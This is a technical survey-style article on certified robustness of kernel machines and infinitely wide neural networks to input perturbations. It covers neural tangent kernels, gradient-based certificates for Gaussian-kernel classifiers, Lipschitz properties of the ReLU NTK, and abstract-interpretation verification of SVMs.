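# Certified robustness of infinitely wide and kernel-regime neural networks to input perturbation

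## Certified radii, kernel machines and infinitely wide networks

Certified robustness concerns what one can prove about a classifier's prediction when its input may change by a bounded amount. The subject grew out of the discovery that an accurate image classifier that labels a photograph correctly will often mislabel a copy with differences too small for the eye to notice, and may do so with high confidence. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that many defences that looked effective failed once more advanced attacks appeared. A robustness certificate is a proof, for one trained model and one input, that no change smaller than a stated size alters the predicted class, whatever method an attacker uses.

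Such proofs are hard to obtain for ordinary neural networks but easier in a limiting case. When the layers are wide enough, and the initial weights and learning rate are suitably scaled, training turns the network into a kernel machine. The output of this older type of model is a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training examples. Because this sum is an explicit formula, one can bound its value.

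### Balls, radii and attacks

A classifier with one output per class assigns an input x to the class c with the largest output. A perturbation δ changes x to x + δ, and the size of δ depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any coordinate (such as a pixel), and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The perturbation ball of radius r is the set of all inputs within distance r of x in a stated norm.

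The true radius at x is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, wrote it as the problem of minimising ‖δ‖_p subject to some other class reaching at least the output of class c at x + δ, so a tie counts as a change. Requiring x + δ to be a legal input, such as an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, can enlarge the true radius but not reduce it. The problem is typically non-convex, so a solver is not guaranteed to find the minimum.

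The remaining option is to bound the true radius from below and above. A certified radius is a proven lower bound. Zero is always a valid lower bound, which Weng and colleagues call trivial. An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the prediction, and if it succeeds, the perturbation's size is an upper bound. A failed attack does not prove a lower bound, since a better search might have succeeded. The simplest attacks follow the gradient. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) describes the fast gradient sign method, which moves every coordinate by the same amount ε in whichever direction increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps of this kind and projects the result back into the ball whenever it leaves.

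Tightness is how close the certified radius is to the true one. Weng and colleagues measure it as the ratio of the true radius to the certified radius, which is 1 at best. On small networks, they computed the true radius with an exact solver called Reluplex and found that it was two to three times their certified radius. Exact solvers do not scale far beyond such networks. Reluplex can take a few hours on a single input to a network with 300 hidden neurons, and the exact problem is NP-complete for networks of rectified linear units (ReLU, the function that returns max(0, z)). Weng and colleagues also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio better than roughly ln n for ℓ1 perturbations of a ReLU network with n neurons.

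For larger models, people compare certificates with attacks. In a typical example, *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) reports the gap between a certified lower bound and the upper bound from PGD, averaged over ten test images and the nine wrong classes for each. A small gap shows that both bounds are good, but a large gap could come from a weak certificate or a weak attack.

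### A case with an exact answer

Linear classifiers need no bracketing. Suppose the prediction is the sign of f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b and that f(x) is positive. To change the sign, δ must lower the output by at least f(x), so ⟨w, δ⟩ ≤ −f(x). Hölder's inequality limits how much a perturbation of given size can achieve:

|⟨w, δ⟩| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The ℓ_q norm is the dual of the ℓ_p norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other. By Hölder's inequality, every perturbation δ that flips the sign must satisfy ‖δ‖_p ≥ f(x)/‖w‖_q. Some δ always attains equality, so the true radius equals this lower bound, the margin f(x) divided by the dual norm of the weights. For several classes and no bias terms, Hein and Andriushchenko give the radius as the minimum of ⟨w_c − w_j, x⟩ / ‖w_c − w_j‖_q over the other classes j.

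The certified radius depends on the norm. For w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 10, the ℓ2 radius is 10/5 = 2, the ℓ∞ radius is 10/7, or about 1.43, and the ℓ1 radius is 10/4 = 2.5. The differences are much larger in high dimensions. If all d weights have equal magnitude, the ℓ∞ radius is smaller than the ℓ2 radius by a factor of √d, which is 28 for an image of 784 pixels. A certified radius therefore means little without its norm, and radii in different norms can't be ranked against each other.

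### Kernel machines

A kernel machine is a linear model in transformed inputs. A feature map Φ sends each input to a vector, possibly of infinite dimension, and the output is g(x) = ⟨β, Φ(x)⟩ + b. When β is a combination of the training points' features, β = Σᵢ αᵢ Φ(xᵢ), the feature vectors enter only through inner products, and the model becomes

g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b, with K(x, x′) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩.

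The function K is the kernel. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which is near 1 for inputs close together and near 0 for distant ones. Fitting the model means choosing the coefficients αᵢ, and three ways of doing this keep appearing in the work on certificates. Below, the labels yᵢ are +1 or −1, the bias b is zero, and **K** is the matrix of kernel values between training points.

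| Model | What the fit minimises | Fitted coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression (KRR) | ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − g(xᵢ))² + (λ/2)‖β‖² | α = (**K** + λI)⁻¹ y |
| Minimum-norm interpolant | ‖β‖², subject to g(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i | α = **K**⁻¹ y |
| Support vector machine (SVM) | ½‖β‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ)) | αᵢ = yᵢ aᵢ, with 0 ≤ aᵢ ≤ C |

KRR penalises squared error and the squared norm of β, with λ setting their relative weight. As λ goes to 0, its solution approaches the minimum-norm interpolant, which fits every label exactly. The SVM uses the hinge loss, which is zero for any training point with yᵢ g(xᵢ) ≥ 1. Points strictly above that threshold receive coefficient zero and drop out of the sum, points below it receive the full weight C, and points exactly on it receive a weight between 0 and C. The SVM's aᵢ have no closed formula, but they solve a convex quadratic problem, so a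 solver can find them reliably. Conventions for the penalty vary, and *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) omits the factor ½ on the squared error in the ridge objective, which puts λ/2 where the table has λ.

The penalty affects certificates as well as accuracy. Along an eigenvector of **K** with eigenvalue μ, KRR divides the labels' component by μ + λ, while the interpolant divides it by μ. When **K** is nearly singular, the interpolant's coefficients can be very large and of both signs, and its output is then a small difference between large terms. Any certificate that bounds the terms one at a time will be loose because it ignores this cancellation.

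The linear-classifier formula holds for a kernel machine in feature space, so the prediction cannot change until Φ(x) has moved a distance of |g(x)|/‖β‖, where ‖β‖² = αᵀ**K**α. But an attacker moves x, and Φ maps a ball around x to a curved set that usually fills only a small part of the feature-space ball containing it. Finding the true radius means solving the problem in input space, which Chen and colleagues state as finding the largest δ for which g stays positive at every point within δ of x₀. Most of the work on certificates for kernel machines goes into bounding g over that input ball without making the bound too loose.

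The formula for g also helps distinguish two kinds of robustness. Perturbing a test input changes the kernel values K(x, xᵢ) but not the coefficients. Corrupting the training data, by altering examples or flipping labels, changes the coefficients and perhaps the points xᵢ. Tsilivis and Kempe set aside earlier work on attacks that alter the training distribution so that the model fails on clean data, and Chen and colleagues likewise distinguish label noise from input perturbation. A certified radius assumes a fixed training set and covers only changes to the test input, so it offers no protection against poisoned training data.

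### Random networks and the last layer

Consider a network with one hidden layer of m units and d-dimensional input,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ vⱼ σ(wⱼ·x/√d),

where σ is the activation function and all the weights start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution. At a fixed input, f(x) is a sum of m independent terms with mean zero, divided by √m. By the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a Gaussian as m grows, and the same holds jointly for the outputs at any finite set of inputs. A random function with that property is a Gaussian process. Its covariance is the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel, which for this architecture is the expected value of σ(w·x/√d) σ(w·x′/√d) over a random w. Radford Neal noted the correspondence for one hidden layer in the 1990s. For deeper networks the covariance at each layer follows from the one below by the same kind of expectation,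 a recursion that Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, prove for fully connected networks of any depth.

The networks discussed so far have been untrained. If we freeze the hidden weights wⱼ at their random values and train only the output weights vⱼ, the network is exactly linear in the trained weights at any width, with the hidden activations as its features, and gradient descent on the squared error is kernel regression. As the width grows, the kernel tends to the NNGP kernel. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, call such networks weakly trained.

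*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) also gives these models a Bayesian interpretation. Each random initialization gives a different trained function. In the infinite-width limit, the distribution of these functions is the posterior obtained by taking the Gaussian process as a prior and conditioning on the training labels. Its mean at x is K(x, X)**K**⁻¹y, the minimum-norm interpolant with the NNGP kernel, where K(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and the training points. Its variance is K(x, x) − K(x, X)**K**⁻¹K(X, x), which does not depend on the labels.

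### Training every layer

When the hidden weights train too, the network is no longer linear in its parameters, and the route to a kernel machine goes through an approximation. Write w for the vector of all weights and w₀ for its initial value. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ⟨∇f(w₀, x), w − w₀⟩,

where the gradient is with respect to the weights. Apart from the initial output, the right-hand side is a kernel machine. Its feature map is x ↦ ∇f(w₀, x), its weight vector β is w − w₀, and its kernel is the inner product of the gradients at two inputs, Θ(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩. Jacot and colleagues named this the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The model is linear in the weights only. It remains non-linear in x, which is why the exact radius of a linear classifier does not carry over.

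The same kernel appears if one follows training directly. Under gradient descent with an infinitesimal step on half the squared error, the weights move at the rate dw/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ). By the chain rule, the output at any input x then moves at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Θₜ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

This equation is exact for any differentiable network. The trouble is the subscript: Θₜ depends on the current weights and changes as they do. If it stays fixed at Θ, the equation is linear and has a closed solution. The errors on the training set shrink as exp(−Θt), and as t grows the output tends to

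f∞(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)).

If the initial output f₀ is zero, the trained network is the minimum-norm interpolant with the NTK. If f₀ is random, each trained network differs from the interpolant by a random offset, and only the average over initialisations equals it. Lee and colleagues note that the resulting distribution, unlike the one from training the last layer alone, is not the posterior of any probabilistic model. A radius certified for the NTK interpolant therefore applies only to a network whose output starts at zero. Adding a norm penalty during training relaxes this condition, because the influence of the initial function then decays over time. The penalty also leads to other kernel machines, including the SVM. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) describes the general gain as replacing a highly non-convex problem with a convex one.

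All of this assumes that Θ stays fixed, which requires conditions on the network's scale, its width and how far its weights move.

Whether an infinitely wide network becomes a kernel machine depends on how it is scaled with width. Jacot and colleagues put a factor of 1/√width in front of each layer's sum and draw the weights from a standard normal, which is now called the NTK parameterisation. Ordinary code builds the factor into the initial weights instead, and Lee and colleagues show that the linear behaviour survives there if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/width. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) multiplies the output of a two-layer network of width m by a general factor α(m), and shows that the network behaves like its linearisation whenever m·α(m) grows without limit. A factor of 1/√m meets this condition, but 1/m does not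 and leads instead to the mean-field limit, in which the hidden features keep changing during training however wide the network is.

Jacot and colleagues took the layer widths to infinity one after another and analysed training over a finite time. Lee and colleagues analysed training without a time limit. They showed that the gap between the network and its linearisation is at most of order 1/√width if the learning rate is below a threshold and the limiting kernel matrix has no zero eigenvalue. Their proof requires an activation whose derivative has no jumps, which excludes ReLU. Arora and colleagues covered ReLU networks with a proof that uses explicit widths instead of a limit.

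Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, observe that whether the weights of a wide network hardly move during training depends on how the movement is measured. Each weight in a one-hidden-layer network of width m moves by about 1/√m, which vanishes as m grows. The Euclidean length of the whole change does not vanish, because the output must change by a fixed amount to reach the labels. The common explanation of this "lazy training" regime, that wide networks are linear because their weights hardly move, is therefore misleading. They become linear because their curvature shrinks. For a hidden layer with scalar input x, smooth activation σ and fixed output weights vᵢ, the Hessian is diagonal, with entries (1/√m) vᵢ σ″(wᵢx) x². Its norm is the size of the largest entry, of order 1/√m, while the gradient keeps a norm of order 1. The second-order term of the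 Taylor expansion therefore vanishes over a ball of any fixed radius around the initial weights w₀, and training never leaves such a ball.

Chizat and colleagues had attributed this linear behaviour to the scale of the output. Almost any model will train as if linear if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large constant. Both accounts require the product of the initial error and the ratio ‖second derivative‖/‖gradient‖² to be small. Rescaling in effect shrinks the initial error, and width shrinks the ratio. Liu and colleagues' account better describes the standard NTK setting, where the initial error is not small. It also shows that the result fails if the network applies a non-linear function to its output or has a single narrow layer in the middle. Either one keeps the curvature from vanishing, so the kernel changes during training no matter how wide the other layers are.

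### The kernel of a two-layer ReLU network

For the one-hidden-layer network above with ReLU activation, both sets of weights contribute to the NTK, and both contributions have closed forms. Let θ be the angle between x and x′. The output weights contribute the NNGP kernel,

(‖x‖‖x′‖/2πd) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ).

The hidden weights contribute ⟨x, x′⟩/d times the probability that a random unit is active at both inputs, which is (π − θ)/2π. With u = cos θ, the sum is the formula that Chen and colleagues use in their certificate:

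Θ(x, x′) = (⟨x, x′⟩/d) · (π − arccos u)/π + (‖x‖‖x′‖/2πd) · √(1 − u²).

For identical inputs (u = 1), the second term vanishes and the kernel equals ‖x‖²/d, with half coming from each set of weights. For orthogonal inputs (u = 0), the first term vanishes and the kernel equals ‖x‖‖x′‖/(2πd), which comes entirely from the output weights and is about 16% of the value for identical inputs of the same length. The angle between two images with non-negative pixel values is never more than 90°, so under this kernel every training image with a non-zero coefficient contributes to every prediction, however little it resembles the test image.

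The formula also implies that doubling x doubles Θ(x, x′), so without a bias the sign of g depends only on the direction of the input. Shrinking x to zero brings the output to zero, which is a tie, so the true radius in any norm is at most the norm of x. The kernel's overall constant is a matter of convention. Arora and colleagues scale their layers differently, and their kernel for this network is 2d times as large. This factor does not affect the interpolant, but in KRR, multiplying the kernel by 2d while holding λ fixed has the same effect as dividing λ by 2d, which is a factor of 1,568 for 784-pixel images. Values of λ from different papers are therefore comparable only when their kernels have the same scale.

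The formula also has a kink at θ = 0. For two inputs of equal length at a small angle θ, the kernel falls from its maximum by a fraction of about θ/2π. The squared distance between two feature vectors is Θ(x, x) + Θ(x′, x′) − 2Θ(x, x′), so the features move by about √(θ/π) relative to the length of Φ(x). A rotation of 0.01 radians moves them by 5.6%, and a rotation one hundred times smaller still moves them by 0.56%. For small perturbations, the feature-space radius |g(x)|/‖β‖ therefore corresponds to a very small radius in input space. The kink comes from the hidden weights, since the NNGP part is flat at θ = 0. The Gaussian kernel has no kink either. Nearby inputs at distance r have features about √(2γ)·r apart, so feature distance is proportional to input distance.

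## A gradient bound for Gaussian-kernel classifiers

The Gaussian kernel is smooth, so a classifier built from it has a gradient at every input, and a bound on that gradient limits how fast the outputs can change. Hein and Andriushchenko used such a bound to build a certificate, which they evaluated for Gaussian-kernel classifiers and for networks with one hidden layer. They presented it as the first formal guarantee for individual inputs. The certified radius is roughly the gap between the predicted class's output and the next-highest output, divided by the fastest rate at which that gap can shrink near the input.

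### The theorem

Let c be the predicted class at x, and for every other class j let gⱼ = f_c − fⱼ be the lead over j. Theorem 2.1 assumes that the outputs are continuously differentiable, meaning that their gradients exist everywhere and vary without jumps. Let Lⱼ(R) be the largest value of ‖∇gⱼ(y)‖_q over all y in the ℓ_p ball of radius R around x, with 1/p + 1/q = 1 as before. Then no perturbation smaller than

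ρ = max over R > 0 of min{ minⱼ gⱼ(x)/Lⱼ(R), R }

changes the prediction.

For the proof, fix a class j and a perturbation δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ R. The fundamental theorem of calculus, applied along the straight line from x to x + δ, gives

gⱼ(x + δ) = gⱼ(x) + ∫₀¹ ⟨∇gⱼ(x + tδ), δ⟩ dt.

By Hölder's inequality, the integrand is never below −‖∇gⱼ(x + tδ)‖_q ‖δ‖_p. The whole line lies inside the ball, so the gradient norm along it is at most Lⱼ(R), and therefore

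gⱼ(x + δ) ≥ gⱼ(x) − Lⱼ(R)‖δ‖_p.

The lead over class j stays positive as long as ‖δ‖_p is less than gⱼ(x)/Lⱼ(R), so the leads over all rival classes stay positive when ‖δ‖_p is less than the smallest of these ratios. The argument holds only inside the ball of radius R, so the certified radius is the smaller of R and that smallest ratio.

The last step is to choose R. The certified radius is the smaller of R and the ratio of the lead to the gradient bound L(R). Increasing R raises the first limit, but the larger ball may include steep regions far from x, which increase L(R). Since the ratio never increases with R, the best R is the one that equals the ratio, and a binary search finds it. For example, if the lead is 1 and L(R) = 1 + R, then R = 0.3 certifies a radius of 0.3 and R = 1 certifies 0.5, but the best choice, R ≈ 0.62, certifies 0.62. For a linear classifier, the gradient is constant,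 so R can be arbitrarily large and the theorem gives the exact radius.

### Bounding the gradient over a ball

The theorem leaves open how to compute Lⱼ(R), and here the choice of model matters. For a kernel classifier, the lead over one rival is g(y) = Σᵣ αᵣ K(y, xᵣ), where αᵣ is now the difference between the two classes' coefficients for training point r. With the Gaussian kernel and the ℓ2 norm, the squared length of the gradient is a double sum over training points:

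‖∇g(y)‖² = 4γ² Σᵣ Σₛ αᵣαₛ ⟨y − xᵣ, y − xₛ⟩ exp(−γ‖y − xᵣ‖² − γ‖y − xₛ‖²).

Finding the exact maximum over a ball is hard because thousands of terms change at once as y moves. Proposition 2.1 in the paper bounds each term separately and adds the bounds. With y = x + h and u = ⟨h, 2x − xᵣ − xₛ⟩ + ‖h‖², moving from x to y changes the inner product in the term by u and the sum of the two squared distances by 2u. Over the ball, u ranges from −MS + M² to RS + R², where S = ‖2x − xᵣ − xₛ‖ and M = min(S/2, R). The proposition uses an upper bound on the rest of the term when αᵣαₛ is positive and a lower bound when it is negative.

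Some of the bound's slack comes from the individual terms. When αᵣαₛ and the inner product are both positive, the proposition multiplies the largest inner product by the largest exponential, even though the inner product is largest at the largest u and the exponential is largest at the smallest u. Each term depends on h only through u, so its exact maximum has a closed form that takes about the same amount of computation.

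Most of the slack probably comes from adding up the terms, because the bound takes the worst y separately for each pair of training points, while an attacker has to choose one y for all of them. Suppose two training points almost coincide and have coefficients 10 and −9. Together they behave like one point with coefficient 1. If each pair's factor can vary by 10% over the ball, the termwise bound on the squared gradient is 1 + 0.1 × (10 + 9)² = 37.1 times its value at x, but the true maximum is only about 1.1 times that value. The gradient bound is therefore nearly six times too large, which makes the certified radius too small by the same factor. Hein and Andriushchenko called elementwise bounding "quite pessimistic" and left better bounds to future work.

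The double sum also takes a lot of computation. The MNIST training set of handwritten digits has 60,000 images, so the sum covers 3.6 billion ordered pairs for each test image, rival class and trial value of R.

For a network with one hidden layer, the corresponding double sum runs over hidden units instead of training points. Hein and Andriushchenko used the softplus activation, (1/a) log(1 + exp(az)), a smooth version of ReLU whose slope increases with z. Moving the network's input by at most R changes the input to a unit with weight vector uᵣ by at most R‖uᵣ‖, so the unit's slope stays between its values at the two ends of that range. For each term in the sum, Proposition 2.2 uses whichever end of the range makes the term largest. With 1,024 hidden units, the sum has only about a million pairs. The method extends to deeper networks in principle, but it has to treat almost every path through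 the network separately, so the amount of computation grows quickly.

### Local against global bounds

A simpler certificate uses one Lipschitz constant for the whole input space, a number L such that g never changes by more than L times the distance the input moves. For the one-hidden-layer network, one such constant is the length of the difference between the two classes' output weights, multiplied by the largest singular value of the input weight matrix. This constant only has to be computed once and doesn't require choosing R.

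The drawback is that the steepest point anywhere determines the global constant. An ideal robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions and changes sharply between classes, so its global constant reflects those sharp changes even at inputs far from them. The local bound depends only on the ball around the input. Bounding the gradient of the difference f_c − fⱼ is also better than adding separate bounds for the two outputs. A steep component shared by both outputs has no effect on the decision and cancels in the difference, but it inflates the sum.

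Hein and Andriushchenko compared the radius from the global constant with the radius from the local bound on their networks. On average, the global radius was between 21% and 69% of the local one on MNIST, depending on the regulariser, and between 13% and 24% on CIFAR-10. They concluded that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks. That conclusion has held up less well for networks whose training takes the bound into account. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) builds a more accurate Lipschitz estimate into the training loss and reports results competitive with the state of the art on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet.

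For Gaussian-kernel classifiers, either the termwise bound or a global Lipschitz bound could give the larger certified radius. Feature vectors of inputs at distance r are at most √(2γ)·r apart, so g has the global Lipschitz constant √(2γ)‖β‖ and a certified radius of g(x)/(√(2γ)‖β‖). *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Fiedler, 2023) studies general conditions under which a kernel gives such a constant. The global bound doesn't adapt to the input's neighborhood, but it accounts for cancellation between coefficients, because ‖β‖² = αᵀ**K**α keeps their signs. In the example with coefficients 10 and −9, ‖β‖ is close to 1, while the termwise bound misses the cancellation. Both radii are valid lower bounds, so a user can compute both and report the larger one.

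### The Cross-Lipschitz regulariser

A large certified radius needs a large lead and a small gradient difference. Ordinary training already increases the lead, so Hein and Andriushchenko added a penalty on the gradient differences at the n training points, averaged over all pairs of the K classes:

Ω(f) = (1/nK²) Σᵢ Σₗ Σₘ ‖∇fₗ(xᵢ) − ∇fₘ(xᵢ)‖².

Training then minimises the average cross-entropy loss plus λΩ. Adding the same function to every output does not change the loss, the penalty or the decision. For kernel classifiers Ω is convex in the coefficients, so the training problem stays convex. The usual penalty ‖β‖² also restrains higher derivatives of the classifier, which Hein and Andriushchenko considered irrelevant to robustness.

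Ω is only a proxy for what the theorem requires, because it controls the gradient at the training points, while the certificate depends on the maximum over a ball. A classifier can be flat at every training point and steep a short distance away. The theorem is therefore consistent with the remark by a NIPS 2017 reviewer of the paper that adversarial examples exist even where the gradient is small.

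### What the experiments found

For the kernel experiments, Hein and Andriushchenko trained on the 60,000 MNIST training images and tested on the 10,000 test images, with pixel values between 0 and 1. They compared fits with no penalty, the usual norm penalty, and the Cross-Lipschitz penalty. They labelled the fit with the norm penalty "K-SVM", but it minimises cross-entropy, so it is kernel logistic regression and not an SVM in the sense used here. Their attack linearised the outputs at the original image and solved for the smallest allowed perturbation that would change the difference between two outputs by a set amount. They used a binary search over that amount to find a point on the decision boundary. The results, with average ℓ2 perturbation sizes, were as follows.

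| Penalty | Test error | Attack (upper bound) | Certified radius (lower bound) | Ratio of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.23% | 2.39 | 0.037 | 65 |
| Norm | 1.48% | 1.91 | 0.058 | 33 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 1.44% | 3.12 | 0.045 | 69 |

The Cross-Lipschitz fit had the lowest test error and took the largest perturbations to fool. But the certified radii are tiny in all three cases. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels, a perturbation of size 0.058 changes each pixel by 0.002, or about half a grey level on the 0 to 255 scale. By the same measure, the attack on the same classifier needed about 17 grey levels per pixel. Part of the gap may come from the attack, which could have missed smaller perturbations. It also had to produce valid images, while the certificate covers all inputs in the ball. Hein and Andriushchenko attribute the weakness of the kernel certificates mainly to the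 loose bound.

The three fits also rank differently by certified radius than by attack distance, which matters when researchers use certified radius to rank models. The norm-penalised classifier has the largest certified radius and the smallest attack distance. A plausible explanation is that the norm penalty keeps the coefficients small, which reduces the termwise slack even if the true radius is no larger. Hein and Andriushchenko certified only the best-performing parameter setting for each fit because of the computation required, so their results are not enough to test this explanation.

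The certified lower bounds were closer to the upper bounds from attacks for networks with one hidden layer. On MNIST, Cross-Lipschitz regularisation improved both bounds over the two standard regularisers, weight decay and dropout, with similar or better test error. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set, also improved both bounds, but rotating and cropping the images did not. The results on CIFAR-10 were mixed, with no clear gain in the certified radii. The regulariser was also tested in supplementary experiments on a residual network with 32 layers of parameters, where it made the required attack perturbations two to three times larger and slightly reduced accuracy. This gain was measured only with attacks, because no certificate was available for a network of that depth.

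The attack distance can be a better guide than it first appears, as one MNIST image of a "1" illustrates. The norm-penalised kernel classifier changed its prediction after a perturbation of size 1.2, and the Cross-Lipschitz one after 3.5. Hein and Andriushchenko thought the second altered image was borderline between a 1 and an 8, so the new label was arguably right. The NIPS reviewer who checked the theorem's proof found it correct, but thought the experiments uninformative because the models were simple and the datasets small.

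### The gradient of the ReLU NTK

An infinitely wide ReLU network doesn't meet the theorem's assumption of continuous differentiability, because its kernel has a kink where two inputs align. In terms of the angle θ between x and a training point xᵢ, the two-layer kernel is

Θ(x, xᵢ) = (‖x‖‖xᵢ‖/2πd) · h(θ), with h(θ) = 2(π − θ) cos θ + sin θ.

The kernel falls at the same rate whichever way x rotates, so the kink at θ = 0 is shaped like the tip of a cone, and the gradient doesn't exist there. The same happens at every positive or negative multiple of xᵢ, although a non-negative image can't be a negative multiple of another.

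Bietti and Mairal (2019) proved in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* that the NTK's feature map is not Lipschitz, which seems at first to rule out any gradient certificate. As two inputs approach each other, the ratio of the distance between their features to the distance between the inputs can grow without limit. The kernel's derivative with respect to u = cos θ diverges like 1/√(1 − u²) as the inputs align.

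For a fixed training point xᵢ, however, the gradient with respect to x stays bounded. The cosine u changes more slowly as x aligns with xᵢ, at a rate of √(1 − u²)/‖x‖, and this cancels the divergence. Differentiating the formula above along x and perpendicular to it gives a gradient of length (‖xᵢ‖/2πd)√(h(θ)² + h′(θ)²). This is largest as θ goes to 0, where it is about 1.013‖xᵢ‖/d. Any fitted NTK machine g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) is therefore Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, with a constant of at most (1.013/d) Σᵢ |αᵢ|‖xᵢ‖.

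The two results are compatible because the first concerns all functions with ‖β‖ = 1. Bietti and Mairal make such a function very steep by giving two nearby inputs large coefficients of opposite sign. The norm stays at 1 while the coefficients grow. A small ‖β‖ therefore guarantees a small gradient with the Gaussian kernel but not with the ReLU NTK, where one has to look at the coefficients as well.

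The theorem can then be repaired, because its proof needs only the inequality g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L‖δ‖, which holds for any Lipschitz function, differentiable or not. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) derived the guarantee this way in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and extended it to finite ReLU networks by replacing gradients with one-sided directional derivatives. For the NTK, the kinks lie on lines through the origin. These lines have zero volume in two or more dimensions, so the Lipschitz constant on a ball is the supremum of the gradient norm over the points where a gradient exists.

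Applying the theorem still requires a bound on that supremum. Weng and colleagues estimated it from gradients at randomly sampled points, using extreme value theory to extrapolate beyond the largest one sampled. Their score, CLEVER, is practical for large networks, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still presents it as a way to assess robustness. But CLEVER is an estimate, not a certificate, because if the sample misses the steepest region, the score may exceed the true radius. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) adds a guarantee for twice-differentiable classifiers, which covers Gaussian-kernel machines but not ReLU NTK machines.

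Repeating the argument of Proposition 2.1 is also difficult. Bounding the derivative in u and the gradient of u separately gives an infinite bound once the ball touches the line through a training point, which happens at R = ‖x‖ sin θ when θ is less than 90°. If x is itself a training point, the bound is infinite for every R. Working with the angle instead of u keeps the bound finite, but summing over pairs of training points still ignores cancellation. A later section covers interval bounds on the kernel values, which don't require gradients.

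The origin is the other place where g is not differentiable. Because doubling x doubles g(x), the gradient is constant along each ray from the origin, so it is discontinuous at the origin unless g is linear. This does not affect the certificate, because the true radius is at most the norm of x, so no certified ball extends past the origin. Appending a fixed non-zero coordinate to every input, which Bietti and Mairal mention as a way to remove the scaling property, also removes this kink. It also confines the alignment kinks to the training points, since two extended inputs can point in the same direction only if they are equal.

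One could instead certify through feature space, which preserves cancellation, but the cone makes the certified radius much smaller when the margin is small. In Bietti and Mairal's normalisation, features of inputs x and y differ by at most √(min(‖x‖, ‖y‖)·‖x − y‖) + 2‖x − y‖. For an input of length 1 with g(x)/‖β‖ = 0.1, this certifies a radius of about 0.007. If only the last layer trains, the features move no further than the inputs, and the same ratio certifies a radius of 0.1. At a ratio of 0.01, the two radii are about 0.0001 and 0.01. Bietti and Mairal saw the same square-root growth in an experiment with convolutional kernels, where small deformations of a digit moved its NTK features further than its last-layer features.

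A smooth activation removes the problem. For softplus with a = 1, Bietti and Mairal calculated that the NTK's feature map is Lipschitz on the unit sphere with a constant of about 1.75. Adding ReLU layers doesn't help, because Bietti and Bach (2020) showed in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* that the kink remains at any depth. They also showed that deep and shallow ReLU NTKs have essentially the same smoothness as the Laplace kernel, which decays exponentially with distance and has a similar point at zero distance. Their recursion for the deep kernel also gives the steepness of the cone. For a network of L layers and two inputs of equal length at a small angle θ, the kernel falls from its maximum by a fraction of about (L − 1)θ/(2π), so the cone of a ten-layer network is nine times as steep as that of a two-layer one.

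## Verifying support vector machines with abstract interpretation and Lagrangian duality

A gradient certificate limits how fast a classifier's output can change. Another approach is to bound the output itself over the whole perturbation ball and check whether the bound allows the sign to change. Ranzato and Zanella (2019) took this approach in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* with a tool called SAVer, which to their knowledge was the first formal verifier for SVMs. SAVer uses abstract interpretation, a technique from software engineering that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the late 1970s. It proves properties of a program by running the program on sets of values instead of single values. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes how avionics engineers use it to prove that C programs of a few million lines contain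 no run-time errors.

### Evaluating the kernel sum on a set

An SVM's output g(x) is a kernel sum over its support vectors, the training points with non-zero coefficients. SAVer replaces the perturbation ball with a set described by a few numbers, then evaluates the formula on sets, where each step must return a set containing every value the ordinary step could produce. The result is an interval that contains g(x′) for every x′ in the ball. If the interval lies entirely on one side of zero, the prediction cannot change. If it contains zero, SAVer returns "don't know", because the interval may be wider than the true range. SAVer rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so floating-point error does not invalidate the proof.

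The ℓ∞ ball of radius δ is a box, and the simplest way to describe it is to give each pixel its own interval [xⱼ − δ, xⱼ + δ], clipped to [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic is exact for each single operation but can lose precision when an expression uses the same quantity twice. If x lies in [−c, c], for example, it evaluates x − x as [−2c, 2c] because it treats the two occurrences as independent. A kernel sum uses every pixel once per support vector, so this loss of precision affects the whole sum.

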